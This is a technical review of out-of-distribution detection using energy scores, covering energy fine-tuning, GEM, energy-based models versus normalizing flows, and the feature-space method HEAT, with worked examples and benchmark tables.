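In practice, the average logit is nearly the same for every image, familiar or not. Most classifiers compute their logits in a last linear layer, which multiplies a feature vector by one weight vector per class. Since the gradients cancel across classes, plain gradient descent never changes the sum of those weight vectors. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pulls the sum towards zero, so the features barely affect the average logit. The energy of an ordinary classifier therefore mostly measures how far the top logits rise above the average. This makes it closely related to confidence, and it does not use the freedom that JEM uses to represent density.

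Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that even a perfect classifier can have an energy that does not follow density. Their setting is a mixture of Gaussian classes with the same covariance. One set of logits that gives the correct class probabilities is minus half the squared distance from each class mean, measured in standard deviations. Another is a linear function of the input, which is what the last layer of a network computes. With two classes centred at 2 and −2, each with variance 1, the two sets are as follows:

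| Input x | Linear logits | Energy | Distance logits | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, −6 | −2.0 | 0, −8 | 0.0 |
| 0 | −2, −2 | 1.3 | −2, −2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 18, −22 | −18.0 | −32, −72 | 32.0 |

Both sets of logits give the same class probabilities everywhere. The point x = 10 lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so data almost never occur there. The distance logits give this point a high energy, but the linear logits give it a much lower energy than they give the centre of a class, which makes it look extremely typical.

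Morteza and Li defend a modified energy score, GEM, although they are sometimes cited in defence of the original. GEM fits a Gaussian to each class in the network's feature space and uses distances in that space to compute the logits. It follows the true density of the features if they are Gaussian with a shared covariance. On CIFAR-100, GEM lowers mean FPR95 from 73.60 to 57.03 over the same six test sets. On CIFAR-10, it raises FPR95 from 33.01 to 37.21 but improves AUROC from 91.88 to 93.23. An older score, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, gives almost the same FPR95 (57.01 on CIFAR-100 and 36.96 on CIFAR-10) with no guarantee of following the density exactly. The gain on CIFAR-100 probably comes from measuring distances between features, and exact alignment with a density seems to add very little.

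A simpler explanation for why the plain energy works is that familiar inputs tend to produce longer feature vectors. If the biases are small, doubling the feature vector roughly doubles every logit. Logits of 6, −3 and −3 become about 12, −6 and −6, and the energy falls from about −6 to about −12 while the predicted class stays the same. A network trained on animals and vehicles may respond weakly to a picture that contains neither, because few of its learned features are present, and the short feature vector would then give a high energy. A striped surface that strongly activates a few features would get a low energy, even if such surfaces are rare in the training data. This explanation does not rely on probability density, and it predicts that the score will fail on out-of-distribution inputs that trigger the learned features.

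A later paper, *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), proves that an out-of-distribution input has a higher energy than a random familiar one with high probability, but under a strong condition. Some altered training sample must already have an energy well above that of familiar inputs, by a margin that grows with the sample's distance from the out-of-distribution input. Suppose the energy can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the altered sample has an energy 5 higher than a familiar input. An out-of-distribution input 3 units from the altered sample then has an energy at least 2 higher than the familiar input. The theorem doesn't cover out-of-distribution inputs far from any such sample, so it describes what a training method should achieve and doesn't guarantee that an arbitrary classifier achieves it.

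### Training with auxiliary outliers

Extra training can fix the level of the energy, which ordinary training leaves free. Outlier Exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced shortly before the energy score, trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on images from outside its classes. For ten classes, the target is 0.1 each. This lowers the network's confidence on outliers but still does not fix the energy, because ten logits of 20 (energy −22.3) and ten logits of zero (energy −2.3) both give equal probabilities.

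Liu and colleagues instead train on the energy itself. They start from a finished classifier and add two penalties to its usual loss, with a weight of 0.1:

- for a training image, max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
- for an auxiliary outlier, max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The first penalty is zero when the training image's energy is below the margin m_in, and the second is zero when the outlier's energy is above m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a training image with an energy of −11.19 has a penalty of 139, and an outlier with an energy of −7.11 has one of 4.5. Adding the same constant to every logit can change these penalties, but it leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested that the squared penalties matter partly because they keep the energies within bounds.

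The paper's set-up section appears to swap the two margins. It lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in and values from −15 to −27 for m_out. The appendix gives the best m_in as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, with m_out at −5 for both, and its plot of different margins also uses −3, −5 and −7 for m_out. The loss only makes sense with the appendix's values. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, a training image with energy −6 and an outlier with energy −20 would incur no penalty, although the outlier's lower energy makes it look far more typical. An independent implementation, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, applies the penalties in the same direction as the paper's formula. It sets both margins to −1 by default, which leaves no gap between them, so users need to set their own.

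Another reviewer doubted that two margins were necessary and remained unconvinced after the rebuttal. Liu and colleagues had tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies. The difference was stable, but the energies drifted and training was less stable.

The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection scraped from the web. Fine-tuning took ten passes over the training set, or about six minutes on one GPU. The table gives means over the same six test sets:

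| Training set | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 8.53 | 98.30 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | 3.32 | 98.92 | 4.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 58.10 | 85.19 | 24.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy fine-tuning | 47.55 | 88.46 | 24.58 |

Both methods improve on the untuned energy score for CIFAR-10 (33.01) by far more than that score improved on confidence. Showing the network outliers therefore matters more than the choice of score. Liu, Wang and colleagues label the 8.53 as a softmax score after fine-tuning in *energy ood*, the code released with the paper, so the two methods differ in both loss and score. Scoring the Outlier Exposure network by its energy would have separated the two effects. The researchers also fine-tuned each model only once, with a fixed random seed.

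The method's performance depends a good deal on its outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of Tiny Images. Liu and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their outlier set, but the remaining images still came from the same source as the training data and the near-OOD test set. This probably contributed to the fine-tuned network's AUROC of 0.94 on CIFAR-100, the highest for that pair so far.

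Joshi, Chalasani and Iyer (2022), in *Semantic Driven Energy based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated energy fine-tuning with ImageNet as the outlier set, after removing classes that overlap with CIFAR. For CIFAR-10, they report a mean FPR95 of 4.92 over five test sets, which exclude the cropped LSUN images. The original results average 3.65 over the same five. With the new outliers, FPR95 fell from 5.34 to 2.79 on Textures but rose from 1.04 to 9.31 on SVHN. For CIFAR-100, the mean over five sets fell from 53.9 to 29.1, a bigger difference than the one between Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning. The two groups' experiments may have differed in other details, but the results suggest that the choice of outliers matters at least as much as the choice of loss.

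Joshi and colleagues also weight each logit by how closely the whole set of logits matches that class's average, and they train several layers this way. They report 1.61 for CIFAR-10 and 12.41 for CIFAR-100 with the same outliers.

Training on outliers can make a classifier less accurate on unusual images of the classes it knows. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Outlier Exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most unfamiliar datasets, though not of MNIST. But it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on unusual images of known classes, such as blurred images or photographs from another collection. A network that learns to be unsure about unusual inputs will also be unsure about unusual pictures of familiar objects. The paper did not run this test on energy fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the margins cause the same problem.

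### Results on a common benchmark

Detectors are difficult to compare across papers because papers use different networks and test sets. Zhang and colleagues ran all their methods under the same conditions. The table gives AUROC for near and far OOD. The figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) are averages over three training runs, and those for ImageNet-1K come from one pre-trained network.

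| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 84.8 / 89.0 | – |

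On CIFAR-10, energy and confidence perform about equally well, and the half-point difference on far OOD is smaller than the variation between training runs. At ImageNet scale, energy is four points better on far OOD but no better on near OOD. The largest logit alone gives almost the same results as the energy (76.5 and 89.6 on ImageNet-1K). This is expected if the energy is little more than a smooth version of the largest logit, and it is no evidence that the sum over classes adds information about density.

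ReAct and ASH adjust a network's activations, the values its layers pass on, before computing a score, without changing its weights. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and ASH removes most of the small ones. ASH scores six points higher than the plain energy on far OOD for ImageNet-1K, but about 12 points lower on both near and far OOD for CIFAR-10. These large changes fit the view that the energy depends heavily on the size of the features. If the energy works by estimating density, we would need to explain why discarding most of the features improves the estimate for one dataset and makes it much worse for another.

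Outlier Exposure gives by far the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, it beats confidence by only 1.5 points on near OOD and does slightly worse on far OOD. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on ImageNet-1K because they could not easily find outliers that did not overlap with the test sets. Their main results do not include energy fine-tuning.

Ordinary data augmentation also helps. AugMix, which trains a classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K from 78.2 to 82.2. This is a bigger improvement than the one from switching from confidence to ASH.

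### Flaws in the test sets

Mislabelled test images limit how well a detector can score. Suppose 10% of the images labelled unfamiliar actually show one of the training classes. A perfect detector should accept those images as familiar, and the benchmark would count each one as a mistake. If they rank like any other familiar image, the best possible AUROC is 0.95 and the lowest possible FPR95 is 9.5%. The scores of two good detectors might then differ mainly because of how they treat the mislabelled images.

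Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. For ImageNet-1K, their near-OOD group consists of NINCO and SSB-hard. NINCO has 5,879 images that Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand to avoid ImageNet's classes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

Zhang and colleagues do not use "near" in its usual sense for ImageNet. With 1,000 varied classes, it is hard to say which outside images resemble the training data, so they grouped the test sets by difficulty for existing detectors. The low near-OOD scores on ImageNet therefore follow partly from the definition, and do not by themselves show that detectors fail because the images resemble the training data in content.

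Pre-training can also distort results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared 54 networks and found a sudden jump in detection among some pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. The test set, ImageNet-OOD, is drawn from that collection, so these networks had already been trained on the out-of-distribution images. SSB-hard also comes from ImageNet-21K and raises the same concern.

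Zhang and colleagues also criticize earlier papers for tuning their detectors on the test outliers. In the first version of their own benchmark, the categories used for outlier training overlapped with those in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 keeps the categories for training, tuning and testing separate. It also adds a harder test, which all current methods struggled with. In this test, the detector must accept blurred or stylized pictures of known classes and still reject pictures of new classes.

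### The objection to using a classifier at all

Some critics think the approach itself is mistaken, so better test sets would not answer their objection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that logits express uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to, not about whether it belongs to any of them. A classifier can be unsure which class fits an image that does belong to one of them, and it can also be confident about an image that belongs to none.

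Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should not give any one label high confidence. When the researchers used only such photographs as the familiar images, logit-based scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The researchers found this weakness across the logit-based methods, although in principle the energy should work better than confidence on these images, because several high logits lower the energy.

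A classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar images. A small network trained to distinguish automobiles from trucks in CIFAR-10 classified dogs as trucks with very high confidence, about as high as for real trucks. It had only needed to learn what separates the two vehicles, and dogs fell on the truck side. A network trained on all of ImageNet made a similar mistake with the "striped" images in Textures, which logit-based scores barely separated from familiar photographs. Over 14 ImageNet networks and three test sets, the mean FPR95 was 66.5% for confidence and above 60% for the other logit-based scores, including the energy.

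The same thing happened with text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had an FPR95 of at least 95% on sentence pairs from a different dataset, which is no better than guessing.

Larger networks reduce the problem, but slowly. The researchers tested how well any linear rule could separate familiar from unfamiliar images, given examples of both, by training a linear classifier on the images' features. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large self-supervised network, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. The researchers call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses.

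The argument shows that no score computed from a classifier's logits can be reliable for every possible out-of-distribution input, but such a score may still be useful for particular kinds. ASH's AUROC of 95.7 on far-OOD inputs, for example, would be valuable in many applications. A classifier with more classes also needs more features to tell them apart, so fewer out-of-distribution inputs resemble a known class by accident.

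The paper reports a small test of a seemingly obvious remedy, adding a class for "anything else". The network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Like energy fine-tuning, the extra class worked for out-of-distribution inputs that resembled the ones used in training.

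## A controlled comparison of energy models and normalizing flows

The published results for JEM and the plain energy score cannot show how much generative training alone contributes to detection. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) trained the same small network in several ways and compared it with normalizing flows such as Glow. They found no consistent advantage for energy-based models. They argue that detection improved when labels or changes to the architecture made the network respond more to the content of an image.

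### The design

The energy function is a ten-layer wide residual network for images and a plain five-layer network for tabular data. Three methods train it without labels. Contrastive divergence uses Langevin chains from a replay buffer, with 100 steps per update because training consistently diverged with 20. VERA replaces the chains with a trained generator. Sliced score matching needs no negative samples.

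Score matching fits the slope of log p(x) with respect to the input, which does not depend on Z. In one dimension, with s(x) for the model's slope, it minimizes the average over the training data of

s′(x) + s(x)²/2

Suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v. The slope of the model's log density is −x/v. The score matching loss is the average over the data of the slope's derivative plus half the square of the slope, which is −1/v + 2/v². This is 1 when v = 1 and reaches its minimum of −0.125 at v = 4, the true variance. For images, computing all the second derivatives would take too long, so sliced score matching estimates the first term along random directions. The loss uses only training points, so it doesn't directly raise the energy elsewhere.

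The baselines are a flow (Glow for images, a simpler one for tabular data) and the energy score of the same network trained as an ordinary classifier. The training sets are CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless Drive. To test whether a model recognizes content, Elflein and colleagues use "natural" OOD inputs, which are real data from outside the training distribution, including classes held out from the tabular datasets. They also use "non-natural" inputs, which are noise, constant inputs and images with pixel values left between 0 and 255 instead of rescaled, to test whether the model assigns low density far from the training data.

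The metric is AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution. AUC-PR averages the precision at each point where the detector accepts another in-distribution input. If a detector accepts ten inputs one at a time, and they are in order four "in", two "out", one "in" and three "out", the precision is 1 at each of the first four "in" inputs and 5/7 at the last, so the AUC-PR is 0.94. The AUROC for the same ranking is 0.92.

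With equal numbers of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, random guessing scores 50% and a completely reversed ranking scores 1 − ln 2, or about 30.7%. A score in the low thirties therefore means that the model ranks almost every out-of-distribution input as more typical than the training data.

The paper summarizes its experiments as relative changes in AUC-PR. A rise from 32 to 64 counts as 100%, but one from 80 to 90 counts as only 12.5%. A few very poor baselines can therefore dominate an average.

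### Energy models against flows

The table gives AUC-PR in per cent for the natural image sets. KMNIST contains Japanese characters and NotMNIST contains letters in many fonts.

| Trained on | Tested on | Classifier's energy | Flow | Contrastive divergence | VERA | Score matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 64.5 | 74.7 | 43.9 | 74.0 | 57.7 |
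| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 65.2 | 63.0 | 54.4 | 67.4 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 47.5 | 31.6 | 60.7 | 37.3 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 39.2 | 50.2 | 76.2 | 46.3 | 48.8 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 69.1 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 78.1 | 59.0 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 82.5 | 49.0 | 31.7 | 67.5 | 67.9 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 50.9 | 93.7 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 57.3 |

Elflein and colleagues report average changes relative to the flow of +11.9% for contrastive divergence, +4.3% for VERA and −4.3% for score matching, but do not explain how they averaged. A plain average over all 20 pairs of training and test sets, including the tabular and non-natural ones, gives +2.0%, −4.3% and −13.5%, respectively. Contrastive divergence beats the flow on only two of the ten natural test sets, SVHN and Textures, and almost always ranks MNIST digits as more typical than clothing.

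The reported gains over the classifier's energy are much larger, at 62.9%, 55.0% and 36.4%. They come mainly from tabular and non-natural data, where the classifier often ranks inputs in almost exactly the reverse order. On the eight image sets above, the average changes are only +2%, +6% and −5%. On CIFAR-100, the plain classifier beats every other model in the table.

Elflein and colleagues suspected that energy models might detect out-of-distribution inputs better than flows because they can discard uninformative dimensions, while a flow must keep every dimension to remain invertible. Because the results were uneven, they concluded that being able to discard dimensions matters little.

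### Labels, features and bottlenecks

The other three experiments each change one thing. One adds a classification loss, as in JEM. Another trains the energy model on features from a classifier instead of on pixels. The last inserts bottlenecks into the network, which squeeze the output of each block to a fifth of its size. Averaging AUC-PR over the natural image sets gives:

| Energy model | CIFAR-10: contrastive divergence / VERA / score matching | FashionMNIST: contrastive divergence / VERA / score matching |
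|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no labels | 57.1 / 56.2 / 51.8 | 53.0 / 74.0 / 61.4 |
| With labels | 48.9 / 56.1 / 55.7 | 91.8 / 98.8 / 92.6 |
| On classifier features | 84.1 / 78.7 / 79.4 | 90.5 / 84.6 / 96.6 |
| With bottlenecks | 55.9 / 56.5 / 52.7 | 68.8 / 79.5 / 61.6 |

On the same sets, the plain classifier's energy averages 55.8 for CIFAR-10 and 67.5 for FashionMNIST.

Elflein and colleagues report that labels improve detection of natural inputs by 29.61% on average and worsen detection of non-natural ones by 11.74%. The gain on natural inputs comes from FashionMNIST and the tabular data. On CIFAR-10, the changes are −10.82% for contrastive divergence, −1.16% for VERA and +7.33% for score matching. The paper lists a gain of 47.17% for contrastive divergence on FashionMNIST, but the gain calculated from its own scores is about 92%, which is also roughly the value needed to produce the 29.61%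 average.

These results come close to the comparison missing from the work on JEM, since the networks use the same architecture and score and differ mainly in their training. On FashionMNIST, adding the generative term to a classifier raises the average from 67.5 to more than 90. On CIFAR-10, adding the term makes no difference to the average with two of the three training methods and lowers it with contrastive divergence, the method closest to JEM's original training.

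Elflein and colleagues tested how labels affect the FashionMNIST models by using noise images averaged over blocks of different sizes, much as Serrà and colleagues had done with Glow. The model trained without labels gave smoother noise a higher density, but smoothness had no effect on the model trained with labels. They also altered clothing images to raise their density. The garments became almost indistinguishable under the model without labels but mostly stayed recognizable under the model with labels. The labels made the energy depend more on content, at least for small greyscale images.

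Training on classifier features helps more consistently, with an average gain of 53.65% on natural inputs and 10.98% on non-natural ones. On CIFAR-100, the three energy models trained on features score between 76.7 and 84.7, compared with 62.8 for a classifier's energy. The features therefore seem to contain information about unfamiliar images that the classifier's energy does not use. Compression is unlikely to explain the gain, because a FashionMNIST image has 784 pixels and its feature vector has 640 numbers.

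The paper claims that bottlenecks improve results on natural images with every training method, by 14.76% to 20.18% on CIFAR-10 and by 1.75% to 67.95% on FashionMNIST. The full scores in its appendix do not support this. Each of the six published gains matches, to within a few hundredths of a point, the largest gain on any single natural test set with a bottleneck of a tenth rather than a fifth. With a bottleneck of a fifth, the average changes across the test sets on CIFAR-10 are −2% for contrastive divergence, −1% for VERA and +2% for score matching. On FashionMNIST they are +38%, +8% and +2%. Bottlenecks can help on simple images, but there is little evidence that they help on colour photographs.

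### Why density can grow far from the data

Detection of non-natural inputs worsened further as Elflein and colleagues gave the classification loss more weight. When that weight was large, the model's density grew exponentially as inputs moved away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) had proved a closely related result for a classifier's confidence in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

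A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged. A network has finitely many units, so their on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein and colleagues show that when an input x is multiplied by a growing number β, βx eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as β grows. For almost every direction, the logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a growing margin, so confidence approaches 1.

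Far along such a line, the energy falls if that highest rate is positive and rises if it is negative. Suppose two logits are 3 + 0.5β and 1 − 0.5β. The energy is −3.1 at β = 0, −8 at β = 10 and −53 at β = 100, so the density keeps growing. Subtracting β from both logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged but makes the energy 2 at β = 10 and 47 at β = 100. The classification term is therefore the same in both cases, and only the generative term can favour the second.

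In an ordinary classifier, the average logit also barely varies with the input. If some logits fall as the input moves along a line, others must rise, so the energy almost always falls. Giving the classification loss more weight makes a joint model behave more like this.

If density grows without limit over an unbounded space, Z is infinite and the energy does not define a probability distribution. The problem is less severe for images because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. A simple range check would also reject the unscaled images in Elflein and colleagues' test. The problem matters more for tabular data, which often have no such limits.

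*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2023), a thesis that extends the workshop paper, describes a remedy. The last hidden layer outputs only non-negative numbers, and the final layer gives all of them negative weights. As inputs move away from the data, the hidden outputs grow, so every logit must fall and the energy must rise. For score matching with labels on CIFAR-10, this restriction turned a 28% loss on non-natural inputs into a 48% gain, and raised the gain on natural inputs from 7% to 41%. Behaviour far from the data cannot explain the improvement on natural inputs, and Elflein suggests that the restriction also regularizes training.

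### How reliable the comparison is

The results vary a lot between runs. Contrastive divergence's score of 60.7 on SVHN has a standard deviation of 24.59 points, a range of 36 to 85. Its score on Textures, the other dataset where it beats the flow, has a standard deviation of 17.44. On the unscaled images, the standard deviation reaches 37.96. The paper reports no standard deviations for the flow's image scores or any of the bottleneck scores, so small differences are impossible to interpret.

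Elflein and colleagues also selected models by their AUC-PR on validation outliers, using CelebA and CIFAR-100 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and MNIST and KMNIST for those trained on FashionMNIST. The test also uses those four datasets, which probably makes some scores too high. Even with this advantage, contrastive divergence did no better than guessing on CIFAR-100 and worse than guessing on CelebA.

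Another concern is the small network. In the thesis, Elflein trained a larger one on FashionMNIST with five random seeds per method. Energy fine-tuning here uses uniform noise as its auxiliary outliers:

| Method and score | KMNIST | MNIST | NotMNIST | Noise | Unscaled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, confidence | 97.5 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 33.7 |
| Energy fine-tuning, energy | 100.0 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 82.7 | 30.7 |
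| JEM, energy | 48.9 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 67.4 | 95.1 |

The plain classifier now beats JEM on every set except the unscaled images. With the small network, the model trained with contrastive divergence and labels had scored 93.9 on KMNIST. Some training settings may differ too, but the large benefit of joint training on FashionMNIST does not hold for every network. Energy fine-tuning also ranks the unscaled images in completely reversed order, giving them higher density than the in-distribution images, so training on noise did not stop the density from growing far from the training data.

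### A larger energy model

*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) compares a far larger energy model with modern generators. The model, TEM-XL, has 609 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet with a form of contrastive divergence. It works on compressed codes from a pre-trained autoencoder. During training it usually receives the class label, and an extra loss aligns its internal features with those of DINOv2. Its images are realistic, with an FID of 3.82.

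The comparison includes DiT, a diffusion model, and SiT, a related model that learns a gradual flow from noise to images. Unlike Glow, neither gives an explicit density in a single pass, so Lee and colleagues score these models by their prediction error at one noise level. The table gives AUROC, with iNaturalist holding photographs of species and SUN holding scenes:

| Model | Places365 | SUN | Textures | iNaturalist | Average |
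|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEM-XL | 0.636 | 0.640 | 0.687 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| DiT | 0.669 | 0.505 | 0.439 | 0.777 | 0.598 |
| SiT | 0.621 | 0.513 | 0.426 | 0.733 | 0.573 |
| SiT with DINOv2 alignment | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.780 | 0.549 |

The energy model scores best on three of the four sets but scores below DiT on Places365. These results favor energy models more than Elflein and colleagues' do, but they compare an energy with a prediction error, and the baselines might do better with a different noise level or a likelihood. Lee and colleagues argue that DINOv2 alignment cannot explain the gap, because it did not help SiT. But alignment may affect an energy differently from a prediction error, and they report no detection results for TEM-XL without alignment.

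Even 0.717 is modest compared with the results of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the plain energy score from such a classifier reached 0.895 on far-OOD images, although the test sets only partly overlap.

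## Energy models fitted to learned features

In Elflein and colleagues' comparison, energy models improved most consistently when they learned from a classifier's features instead of pixels. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues, 2023) introduces HEAT, a detector built on this idea. HEAT fits simple densities to the features, trains a small energy model to correct each one, and combines the results. Trained on CIFAR-10, it reached a mean AUROC of 94.8 over six test sets. Each correction added only 0.5 to 1.0 points.

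### From pixels to features

The features here are the vector z that a classifier computes just before its logits. In HEAT, z has 512 numbers for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 pixel values, and 2,048 for an ImageNet photograph, which has about 150,000. Yoon and colleagues note that a Langevin chain of limited length can hardly cover a high-dimensional space, so fewer dimensions make it easier to find useful negative samples. Each step of the chain also takes less compute, because the energy can be a small network.

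Classification training has already moved the features of same-class images close together, so the energy model does not have to learn what each class looks like. HEAT also keeps the classifier's weights fixed, which avoids the loss of accuracy seen in JEM.

### Simple densities and distances

Two older detectors use the same features without training an energy model. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from the mean μ_c of each class, relative to how much the features normally vary:

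d_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

S is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A point 3 units from the class mean has a squared distance of 1 in the first direction and 36 in the second. The score is the distance to the nearest class. A Gaussian mixture, as in Morteza and Li's GEM, has a closely related energy:

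E_GMM(z) = −log Σ exp(−d_c²/2)

where the sum runs over the classes. If the squared distances to two class means are 4 and 36, the energy is 2.0, half the smaller one.

The nearest-neighbour detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature vector to length 1 and scores an image by its distance to the k-th closest training vector. If k is 3 and the three closest training vectors are at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.7. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution.

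How well these detectors work depends a lot on the network. In Lafon and colleagues' tests with a convolutional ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance scored about ten AUROC points lower than nearest neighbours (76.8 against 86.5). With a vision transformer it scored about five points higher (96.0 against 91.1), though the test sets differed. *CORE* (2026) also finds that feature-based detectors have the largest performance gap between the two kinds of network.

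Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that feature vectors vary strongly in length, which violates the Mahalanobis detector's assumption of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Scaling all vectors to length 1 improved Mahalanobis detectors consistently across 44 networks. However, length can carry information about unfamiliar images, and the classifier's energy score probably relies on it, so a detector that normalizes the features loses that information in order to measure their direction better.

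### How HEAT corrects a density

A Gaussian mixture has few parameters and generalizes well, but the real features of a class rarely form a neat ellipse. HEAT keeps the mixture's energy and adds a learned correction:

E(z) = E_GMM(z) + E_θ(z)

Adding energies multiplies densities, so the corrected density is proportional to the mixture's density times exp(−E_θ(z)).

Suppose the mixture gives three regions of feature space probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, where the middle region is the gap between two classes. If real features fall in these regions with frequencies of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, the ideal correction lowers the energy of the outer regions by 0.12 and raises the energy of the gap by 0.69. An unfamiliar image whose features fall in the gap then looks less typical than under the mixture alone.

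The correction is a network with six layers. One training update works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of training images through the frozen classifier to get their features.
2. Draw starting points from the simple density.
3. Move them through 20 Langevin steps down the corrected energy, E_GMM + E_θ.
4. Compute the average of E_θ over the real features minus its average over the samples.
5. Add a penalty of λ times the average of E_θ², and update the correction network only.

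The penalty keeps the correction small, so that it adjusts the simple density instead of replacing it. When λ was too low, the model did not use the mixture and training had problems. When λ was 100, the results were close to those of the uncorrected mixture. Values between 2 and 50 improved results on CIFAR-10, and the researchers used 10.

The chains probably stay close to where they start. Over all 20 steps, the noise moves each feature by only about 0.014. If the gradient steps are similarly small, the negatives are almost the same as samples drawn directly from the Gaussian mixture, and the method resembles noise contrastive estimation with the mixture as the noise distribution.

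Keeping the mixture also makes the energy rise far from the data, where a classifier's energy can fall without limit. At these distances, the mixture's energy grows quadratically and a correction built from ReLU units changes only linearly, so the correction cannot outweigh the mixture.

HEAT applies the same procedure to two other energies. One is the energy score computed from the classifier's logits. The other is a second Gaussian mixture, fitted to the standard deviation of each feature across the image instead of its average. After rescaling the three corrected energies to a common mean and spread, HEAT combines them:

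E_HEAT = (1/β) log Σ exp(β E_k)

The formula approaches the highest of the energies when β is large and positive, and the lowest when β is large and negative. As β approaches zero, it ranks inputs by their average energy, which Lafon and colleagues used for their main results. An image with rescaled energies of 3, 0 and 0 then scores 1, so a single detector that assigns a high energy can still raise the image's score.

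### How much the learned correction adds

The table gives mean FPR95 and AUROC over six test sets: the other CIFAR collection, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN, Places, Textures and SVHN.

| Energy | CIFAR-10, uncorrected | CIFAR-10, corrected | CIFAR-100, uncorrected | CIFAR-100, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's energy | 32.6 / 91.8 | 31.0 / 92.5 | 74.3 / 79.0 | 72.6 / 79.6 |
| Gaussian mixture | 35.1 / 93.3 | 31.5 / 93.8 | 66.2 / 81.3 | 64.9 / 82.1 |
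| Mixture of standard deviations | 32.7 / 92.7 | 30.7 / 93.2 | 70.0 / 79.6 | 68.5 / 80.6 |
| All three combined | – | 23.5 / 94.8 | – | 63.9 / 83.0 |

The correction improves every average, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance, even though the paper reports no variation between runs. But combining the energies helps much more on CIFAR-10, where it lowers FPR95 by about 7 points from the best corrected energy, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 points for a correction.

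The last row is missing two values because the results do not include a combination of the three uncorrected energies. Without those values, it is unclear how much of HEAT's final performance depends on training an energy model, since averaging three simple scores might achieve most of it.

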